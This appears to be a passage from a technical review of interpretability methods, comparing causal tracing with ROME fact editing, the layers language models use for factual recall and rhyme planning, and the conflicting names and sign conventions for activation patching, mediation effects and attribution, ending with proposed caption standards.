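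The researchers made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the target facts, but the fine-tuned model preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

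Meng and colleagues also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to rephrased prompts best around the 18th layer, close to the peaks in the tracing maps. They took this match as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts. However, they compared averages over many facts, and two averages can peak at the same layer even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

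### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

For each of their 652 facts, Hase and colleagues restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers, took the largest effect at any token, and compared it with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

In GPT-J, edits to a layer did not generally work better for facts with a larger tracing effect there, as they should have if tracing located the weights to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that these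 editing methods usually target, but edits within that range still worked.

One weakness of this test is that almost every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the result also held when scores varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came from edits that forced the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, the problem most similar to causal tracing.

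The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, reports a peak at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so with causal masking the clean states at those tokens are identical. If both peaks are at the subject, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how later tokens use those states or from the noise, not from a difference in how the model retrieves the fact at the subject.

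Some editing research still relies on tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traces each of its models and edits the run of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* instead chose its layers by testing edits directly, because it found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly.

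### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a run carries factual information, while editing shows where changing the weights can best alter the answer. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Saynova and colleagues take the same position. Hase and colleagues also suggest that many layers could store a given fact although only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

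This is close to the original conjecture that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. But if edits work at many layers, a successful edit at one layer cannot confirm that the fact was stored there.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows one way an edit can work without changing a stored fact. Suppose an MLP has two neurons. The first is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, but the output matrix gives it zero weight. The second is 0 on both prompts, but the output matrix passes it on. Restoring both neurons has no effect, because the output is 0 either way.

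Suppose a researcher restores only the vector's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The corrupted vector (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The patch has used a difference that doesn't affect the output to activate a direction that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models and showed that patching along one is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. ROME can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway, whether or not the edited weights contained the fact. Ordinary effect maps don't have this problem because they replace whole vectors.

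In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is localized, using a different behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head. The same kind of change at random heads often had no effect, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special.

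Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these stronger edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning the model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored highly with the probes. Truthfulness is much broader than a single fact, so the result may not carry over to ROME. But it shows why researchers need to compare an edit with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere in the model.

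### Replications of factual tracing

Later studies have reproduced parts of the 2022 pattern, but not for every kind of prompt. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are", and found no clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site. Many of their traces of facts also lacked this division.

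Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME edits behave like changes in knowledge. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use instead of knowledge.

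The reversal test is weak evidence for that conclusion. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME changes a fact in only one direction and that the reverse statement needs its own edit. A model could store the two directions separately, in which case the edit would have replaced one and left the other. The toothache example is harder to explain this way, since both prompts test the same fact in the same direction.

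*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) added the noise to the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the effect averaged over layers was 2.23 percentage points at the last token of the relation and at most 0.06 at any other position. Much of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. When the relation comes after the subject, causal masking fixes the effects at the subject tokens at zero. The last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, where large effects are expected.

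Liu and colleagues' evidence from editing is more informative. After ROME changes the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus to British, the model also gives answers related to Britain when asked about his wife. ROME edits the MLP at "Reus", which has no access to the relation because "is a citizen of" comes later, so the edit affects other questions about him. Liu and colleagues instead edited a middle-to-late MLP at the last relation token, with an added constraint to protect other subjects. Their score for leaving other facts about the subject unchanged was over 30% higher than that of earlier methods of this type. Useful edits are therefore possible at a token far from the early site.

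Saynova and colleagues found that only recalled facts produce a clear MLP peak at the early site, which is the clearest support for a link between that site and memory. The peak was missing for ordinary sentences and for cue-based prompts, which used invented people about whom the model could not have stored anything. When the researchers blocked attention from the subject to the last token, the probability of the answer fell by up to 80% for recalled facts but only 7% for ordinary sentences.

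They also checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts used in earlier studies of GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 probably let the model rely on surface cues and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised. These results suggest that the early site is involved in recall, but they do not show which layer's weights store a fact.

### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, looks for the layers that a name must pass through before the model can answer. It tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model got right.

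The first experiment used a procedure called locking. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", locking copied the name's states after one layer into all the higher layers, so that the name received no further processing. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" after locking marks the end of the necessary computation on the name.

A second procedure, isolating, tests which of the layers up to that point are needed. The researchers choose a set of layers, called a path, and pass the name's states directly from one to the next. Every layer in between receives states from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers are unnecessary. The researchers start from the embeddings and make the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeat this from the layer they reach. In the Merkel example, jumping straight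 to layer 5 produced the wrong answer, but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 worked.

To find alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues ran the same search but allowed it to continue past the layer found by locking.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main path: average length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
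| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path: average length | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The path lengths count the embeddings as a layer, so the main paths contain about 4.9 transformer layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen. On average, they skip 0.7 layers in Llama and 2.0 in Qwen. "Non-contiguous" therefore describes Qwen's paths and the alternative paths better than Llama's main paths, two thirds of which skip no layers.

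The last state on a path does not always carry everything the model needs. The researchers kept only that state, feeding it to all the higher layers, and gave the lower layers the states for Bill Gates. The model then failed on 44.5% of the main paths in Llama and 56.05% in Qwen. So in many cases, later tokens must also use information from the name's earlier states.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, as in the network with two lookup tables. They also conclude that models store facts across several layers. Their experiments support this less directly, because a layer may be needed only to convert the name into a form that another layer can use. Hochman and colleagues include such conversions among the possible roles of a path layer.

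The researchers caution that the model may not use the deeper layers on the alternative paths to process the name in a normal run, and that these paths may be remnants of training. Like the backup heads seen in self-repair, they could matter only when an intervention blocks the usual route. Their depth also depends on the procedure. When the skipped layers received the latest state from the path instead of states for another name, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, while the main paths barely changed.

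### Planning a rhyme

The distinction between carrying and storing also matters outside factual recall. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how models complete rhyming couplets. Given the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", a model has to end the second line with a rhyme such as "night". They replaced one state with its value from a version of the first line ending in "fear", and counted how often the new second line rhymed with "fear" instead, as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

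In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line was effective in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, replacing the state at the line break after that word became effective, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the state at the last word stayed effective, and replacing it at the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Probes could recover the rhyme from the line break in these models too, so the state there contained the information, but the models made little use of it.

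Ma and Rui traced the change in Gemma to attention. They changed what five heads in layers 28 and 30 passed from the last word to the line break, which alone changed the rhyme in 57% of completions. Replacing MLP outputs at the line break never changed the rhyme. The peak at the line break therefore marks a place that receives the rhyme from another token, and is not evidence that the weights of layer 33 store which words rhyme.

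The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. A larger test added the average difference between two rhyme groups to the states. It found the same change of position in Gemma and none in the other two models.

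## Which names refer to which measurement, and what goes wrong when they are mixed?

Ma and Rui copied corrupted states into the clean run and called this activation patching. Other researchers use the same name for copying in the opposite direction. To compare the names, let Y(A ← B) be the score when the model runs on prompt A with one activation taken from its run on prompt B. The two patching effects are then

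denoising effect = Y(corrupted ← clean) − Y(corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean ← corrupted)

### Six names for related experiments

Heimersheim and Nanda open their guide by listing activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for one technique. But their table of methods pairs causal tracing with denoising and resample ablation with noising, so two of the listed names refer to opposite experiments. In a footnote, they say that people use "causal tracing" both for the 2022 noise procedure and for denoising in general, and they recommend avoiding the name.

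Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as exact synonyms that mean replacing an activation with its value from a run on another input. They put ablation, such as setting an activation to zero or to its average, and steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, in separate categories. Heimersheim and Nanda use "patching" more broadly and include zero and mean ablation.

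| Name | Used by | Definition | Formula it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues | Restore a clean state after adding noise to the subject | Y(noised ← clean) − Y(noised) |
| Causal tracing | Heimersheim and Nanda, in their table | Put any clean activation into a corrupted run | Y(corrupted ← clean) − Y(corrupted) |
| Causal tracing | Geiger and colleagues | Ablate activations by adding noise | Y(clean) − Y(clean with noise) |
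| Activation patching | Heimersheim and Nanda | Replace activations, in either direction | Either patching effect |
| Activation patching, interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues | Run a base input with activations from a source input | Y(base ← source) |
| Resample ablation | Heimersheim and Nanda | Put a corrupted activation into the clean run | Y(clean) − Y(clean ← corrupted) |
| Causal mediation analysis | Geiger and colleagues | Measure how much of the effect of changing x to x′ passes through a component | Y(x′) − Y(x′ ← x) |
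| Path patching | Wang and colleagues | Let a corrupted sender affect one receiver only | Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the receiver's altered value) |

The third row describes only the first half of the 2022 procedure. Adding noise gives only the total effect, while the map comes from restoring states. Someone who knew causal tracing only as a form of ablation would take the peak at layer 15 for the place where noise does the most damage. (Geiger and colleagues also list the 2022 work under mediation analysis, which fits it better.)

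An interchange intervention tests whether the output matches a prediction, so its formula has no subtraction. In the adding network from earlier, replacing the partial sum 3 with 9 should give 12. If the output is 11, an effect map shows a large effect even though the hypothesis that predicted 12 has failed. A bright entry in the map is therefore weak evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm.

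The term "resample ablation" is also used in causal scrubbing, a method for testing a proposed circuit. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the method replaces activations inside the circuit with values from other inputs that agree on the variable the activation supposedly represents. In the adding network, the replacement for the partial sum of 1 and 2 could come from a run that starts with 3 and 0. If the activation does represent the partial sum, the output stays the same, so a zero effect supports the hypothesis. In a noising map, a reader might take the same zero to mean that the activation is unimportant.

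Path patching also comes in two versions. Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler experiments freeze nothing, so the sender can also affect the receiver through other components. A large effect in the simpler version therefore does not show that the sender affects the receiver directly.

### Three recent papers

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, use "causal tracing" for noising. They trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks, such as finding which of several people is tallest. Some models answered immediately, while others first wrote out the height of each person. The researchers cite the 2022 paper for their method, but they replaced a token in the question and copied corrupted states into the clean run:

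effect = log p(answer, clean run) − log p(answer, patched run)

In the models that answered immediately, the effects were concentrated in layers 1 to 7, while the map for the models that wrote out the heights showed "no clear causal correspondence" between tokens and answer.

This is a noising map, so an empty result means that the model could still answer when each state was corrupted in turn. In causal tracing in the 2022 sense, it would mean that no single state was enough to restore the answer, and a reader might conclude that the information is elsewhere. A model that has written out the heights may be able to get the answer either from the written numbers or from what it memorised about the people. If either route is enough, as in an OR gate, both can score zero even though each carries the full answer. The map would also be empty if the written numbers were left unchanged in the corrupted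 run and so preserved the answer. Reporting the total effect would show whether there was any effect to trace, and a denoising map could reveal the redundancy.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, define activation patching as denoising, which means restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run. They studied two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction, and corrupted the instruction, for instance by changing "left" to "right". Their score, Y, is a loss that measures the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration, so lower is better. Under their formula, Y(corrupted ← clean) − Y(corrupted), a successful restoration gives a negative number. However, they describe their map, which estimates these effects from gradients, as the change in loss from substituting the corrupted activation.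 This reverses the direction of the patch, so a harmful corruption gives a positive number.

This mismatch affects the paper's interpretation. In both the figure caption and the formula, a positive value means that the corruption lowered the loss. But the text explains negative values in the last layers as possible self-repair, in which a corrupted state brings the prediction closer to the demonstration. By the caption, those values mean that the corruption raised the loss, as expected from a wrong instruction even without self-repair.

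Ma and Rui's rhyming experiment patches from corrupted to clean. Its score is the share of completions that rhyme with the corrupted prompt's "fear" instead of the clean prompt's "fright", which fits neither formula above. The experiment tests whether the state from the "fear" prompt is enough to redirect the rhyme. A low score does not show that the original rhyme survived, because the model may have rhymed with neither word.

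Either of these prompts could have been called clean. Calling the "fear" prompt clean would make the same runs a denoising experiment. If the score is the logit difference between the two answers, its value stays the same, because swapping the labels reverses both the sign of the score and the order of the subtraction. Swapping the labels also turns an AND gate into an OR gate, because if "fright" needs two intact states, corrupting either one is enough to lose it. Words like "necessary" and "sufficient" therefore mean little unless the reader knows which prompt received the patch and which answer was scored.

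### Base, source, target and donor

"Clean" and "corrupted" describe the prompts, while several other pairs of names describe their roles in the patch.

| Role | Common names | In denoising | In noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run that receives the activation | base, destination, target, recipient | corrupted | clean |
| Run that supplies the activation | source, donor | clean | corrupted |

A reader who assumes that "source" always means the clean prompt will misread noising maps as denoising maps. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that their "source" and "destination" do not refer to the tokens that attention reads from and writes to. "Target" is even easier to misread, because Geiger and colleagues use "target variables" for the activations to be replaced, while elsewhere the target is often the answer token whose probability is scored.

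Even "from corrupted to clean" has two meanings. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for noising, which copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use almost the same phrase for attribution patching with gradients from the corrupted run. This is denoising, because the activation's value changes from corrupted to clean.

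### Two natural indirect effects

Papers that borrow their terms from causal mediation analysis inherit an older disagreement. Pearl's natural indirect effect, introduced earlier, leaves the patient untreated and changes only the mediator. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defines it with the patient treated and compares the mediator's treated and untreated values. If the clean prompt is the treatment:

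Pearl: natural indirect effect = Y(corrupted ← clean) − Y(corrupted)

VanderWeele: natural indirect effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean ← corrupted)

Pearl's definition of the indirect effect matches denoising, which restores a clean state in a corrupted run. VanderWeele's matches noising, which corrupts a state in a clean run. The 2022 traces measured the denoising effect, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "indirect effect" in VanderWeele's sense. A reader who combined the two literatures might conclude from the 8.7-point peak in GPT-2 XL that corrupting the same state in a clean run would lower the correct answer's probability by 8.7 points, which the 2022 experiment did not test.

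The direct effect is the part of the total effect that does not pass through the mediator. Pearl and VanderWeele define the natural direct effect as Y(clean ← corrupted) − Y(corrupted), the change in score when everything except the mediator goes from corrupted to clean. Geiger and colleagues instead hold the mediator at its clean value, which gives Y(clean) − Y(corrupted ← clean). In the invented Eiffel Tower example, the clean score was 4 and the corrupted score was −3, so the total effect was 7. The denoised score was 1 and the noised score was 2.

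| Definitions | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| VanderWeele | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Geiger and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Only VanderWeele's pair always adds up to the total effect. The other two pairs differ from it by the size of the interaction, which is −2 here. With Pearl's definition, 4/7 of the total effect (57%) passes through the state. Restoring everything except that state recovers 5/7 (71%) rather than the remaining 43%, because some of the information is available by both routes.

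A formula is still ambiguous if its symbols can stand for either prompt. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect of changing the input from x to x′. If x is the corrupted prompt and x′ is the clean one, the formula gives 2, the noising effect. With the prompts swapped, it gives −4, which is the denoising effect with its sign reversed.

In circuit research, "direct effect" often means a component's effect on the output that doesn't pass through later components. For a single head, this is nearly the reverse of the mediation sense, where the direct effect is everything that bypasses the head. The S-Inhibition head L8H6 has a small direct effect in the circuit sense because it works through the Name Movers, so a reader who took "small direct effect" to mean "small effect" would wrongly leave it out of the indirect-object circuit.

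Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly and B strengthens or weakens that signal. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct route from A to the output. Calling B a mediator based on ordinary patching alone assumes the first arrangement.

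### Attribution to inputs, components and training data

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, component attribution scores parts of the network, and data attribution scores training examples. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", feature attribution might give a high score to the word "Needle", component attribution to an MLP in a middle layer, and data attribution to a web page in the training data.

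The basic experiment for data attribution is to remove one training example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This takes far too much compute for a large model, so researchers often use influence functions, which estimate the result from first and second derivatives of the training loss. An effect map involves no change to the training data, so a bright entry at layer 15 doesn't identify the document from which the model learned the fact. Nor does a document's high score identify the layer that uses the fact. Redundancy is a problem in data attribution too, because if the training data contain two copies of a page, removing only one may change almost nothing.

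The three kinds of attribution share many techniques. Zhang and colleagues group the methods by whether they change something and observe the result, use gradients, or fit a linear model. Shapley values, which come from game theory, belong to the first group and exist for all three kinds of attribution. A component's Shapley value is its average effect when added to every subset of the others. If a network has only two components, this equals the mean of the denoising and noising effects. That mean cannot distinguish AND from OR. A reader who mistakes the Shapley value for a patching effect may expect a result that neither the denoising nor the noising experiment gives.

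"Causal attribution" may refer to an effect measured by intervention (exact patching) or to a gradient estimate of that effect. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the two on a subset of layers. The correlation between them was 0.946 for the robot model GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for the other model, π0.5. When the corruption reversed a direction word, the gradient estimates at several of π0.5's layers were close to zero (0.0002 to 0.0013), while exact patching gave clearly negative effects. A reader who mistook the estimates for measured effects would conclude that those layers hardly respond to directions.

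Some gradient methods have an exact causal interpretation. Geiger and colleagues show that integrated gradients can compute the result of an interchange intervention if the baseline is the activations from the source run, although they add that this would be inefficient. This equivalence follows from completeness, so it holds for the replaced vector as a whole and not for single neurons.

### Would a standard vocabulary help?

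Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace part of the confusion to two research communities that developed in parallel, one in natural language processing and one that grew out of computer vision and AI safety. They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability": research on a network's causal mechanisms, any research on its internals, work by the newer community, and interpretability research in general. Under the second meaning, attention rollout and patching maps both count as mechanistic, although attention rollout involves no intervention.

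Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020. The method is often credited to the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, including in a popular guide. Someone who searches only for "causal tracing" will therefore miss the earliest work. Saphra and Wiegreffe want the two communities to work more closely together but do not propose standard names.

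Zhang and colleagues hope that a shared framework will help researchers apply methods from one kind of attribution to another. They acknowledge the opposing view that the three fields have benefited from developing separately, each with its own goals and best practices. Their framework makes clear what a score is attributed to, but it doesn't clarify the direction of patching, since they describe causal tracing and activation patching as names for the same analysis, which uses a restoration run.

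Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state three things instead of agreeing on names. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher makes to the model. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For a noising map, the estimand might be the average fall in logit difference over a set of prompts, and the intervention class might be replacing one whole state at a time. The equivalence class would then include every mechanism that produces the same map, such as the two five-token networks described earlier.

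Besides clarifying terms, the third item requires the researcher to consider what else could have produced the result. Joshi and colleagues argue that if removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour, that does not by itself show that the behaviour could be localised only in that circuit. They also warn that claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is a greater problem for concepts such as "honesty" than for whole states, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with any state replaced.

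A measurement's name is mostly harmless if the paper gives a formula that identifies both prompts and the score, and if the figure uses the same sign. The formula in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, for example, shows at once that its "causal tracing" is noising. The robot study also gives formulas, but its caption and text are inconsistent about what a negative value means. Readers also use names to find papers, and they often see a figure before the appendix. Clear formulas and consistent signs seem more achievable than a standard vocabulary, since Heimersheim and Nanda still disagree with Geiger and colleagues about whether ablation is patching.

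### What a caption should state

Six items would prevent most of the misreadings above:

- **Direction:** which run receives the activation and which supplies it.
- **Replaced activation:** a whole state, an MLP or attention output, or one head, and how many layers or positions the researcher replaces together.
- **Source of the replacement:** another prompt, the same prompt without noise, an average, or zeros. If the corruption is noise, the caption should give its strength.
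- **Score:** the quantity, the answer tokens it uses, and whether a positive entry means that the patch helped or harmed.
- **Normalisation:** the denominator, along with the clean and corrupted scores. If these are 4 and −4, a patch that merely makes both answers equally likely scores 0, which a normalised map shows as 50% restored.
- **Averaging:** the number of prompts, how the researcher selected them, how tokens from different prompts share a column, and whether normalisation came before or after averaging.

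A caption for the 2022 map of whole states could read: "This map shows the denoising effect of restoring one state at a time in GPT-2 XL. Clean states come from the same prompt without noise, and the corrupted run adds noise of 3σ to the subject's embeddings (ten draws). The score is the change in the probability of the correct object, in percentage points, and positive values mean the patch raised it. Scores are not normalised; the probability is 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They are averaged over 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, with tokens grouped by role."
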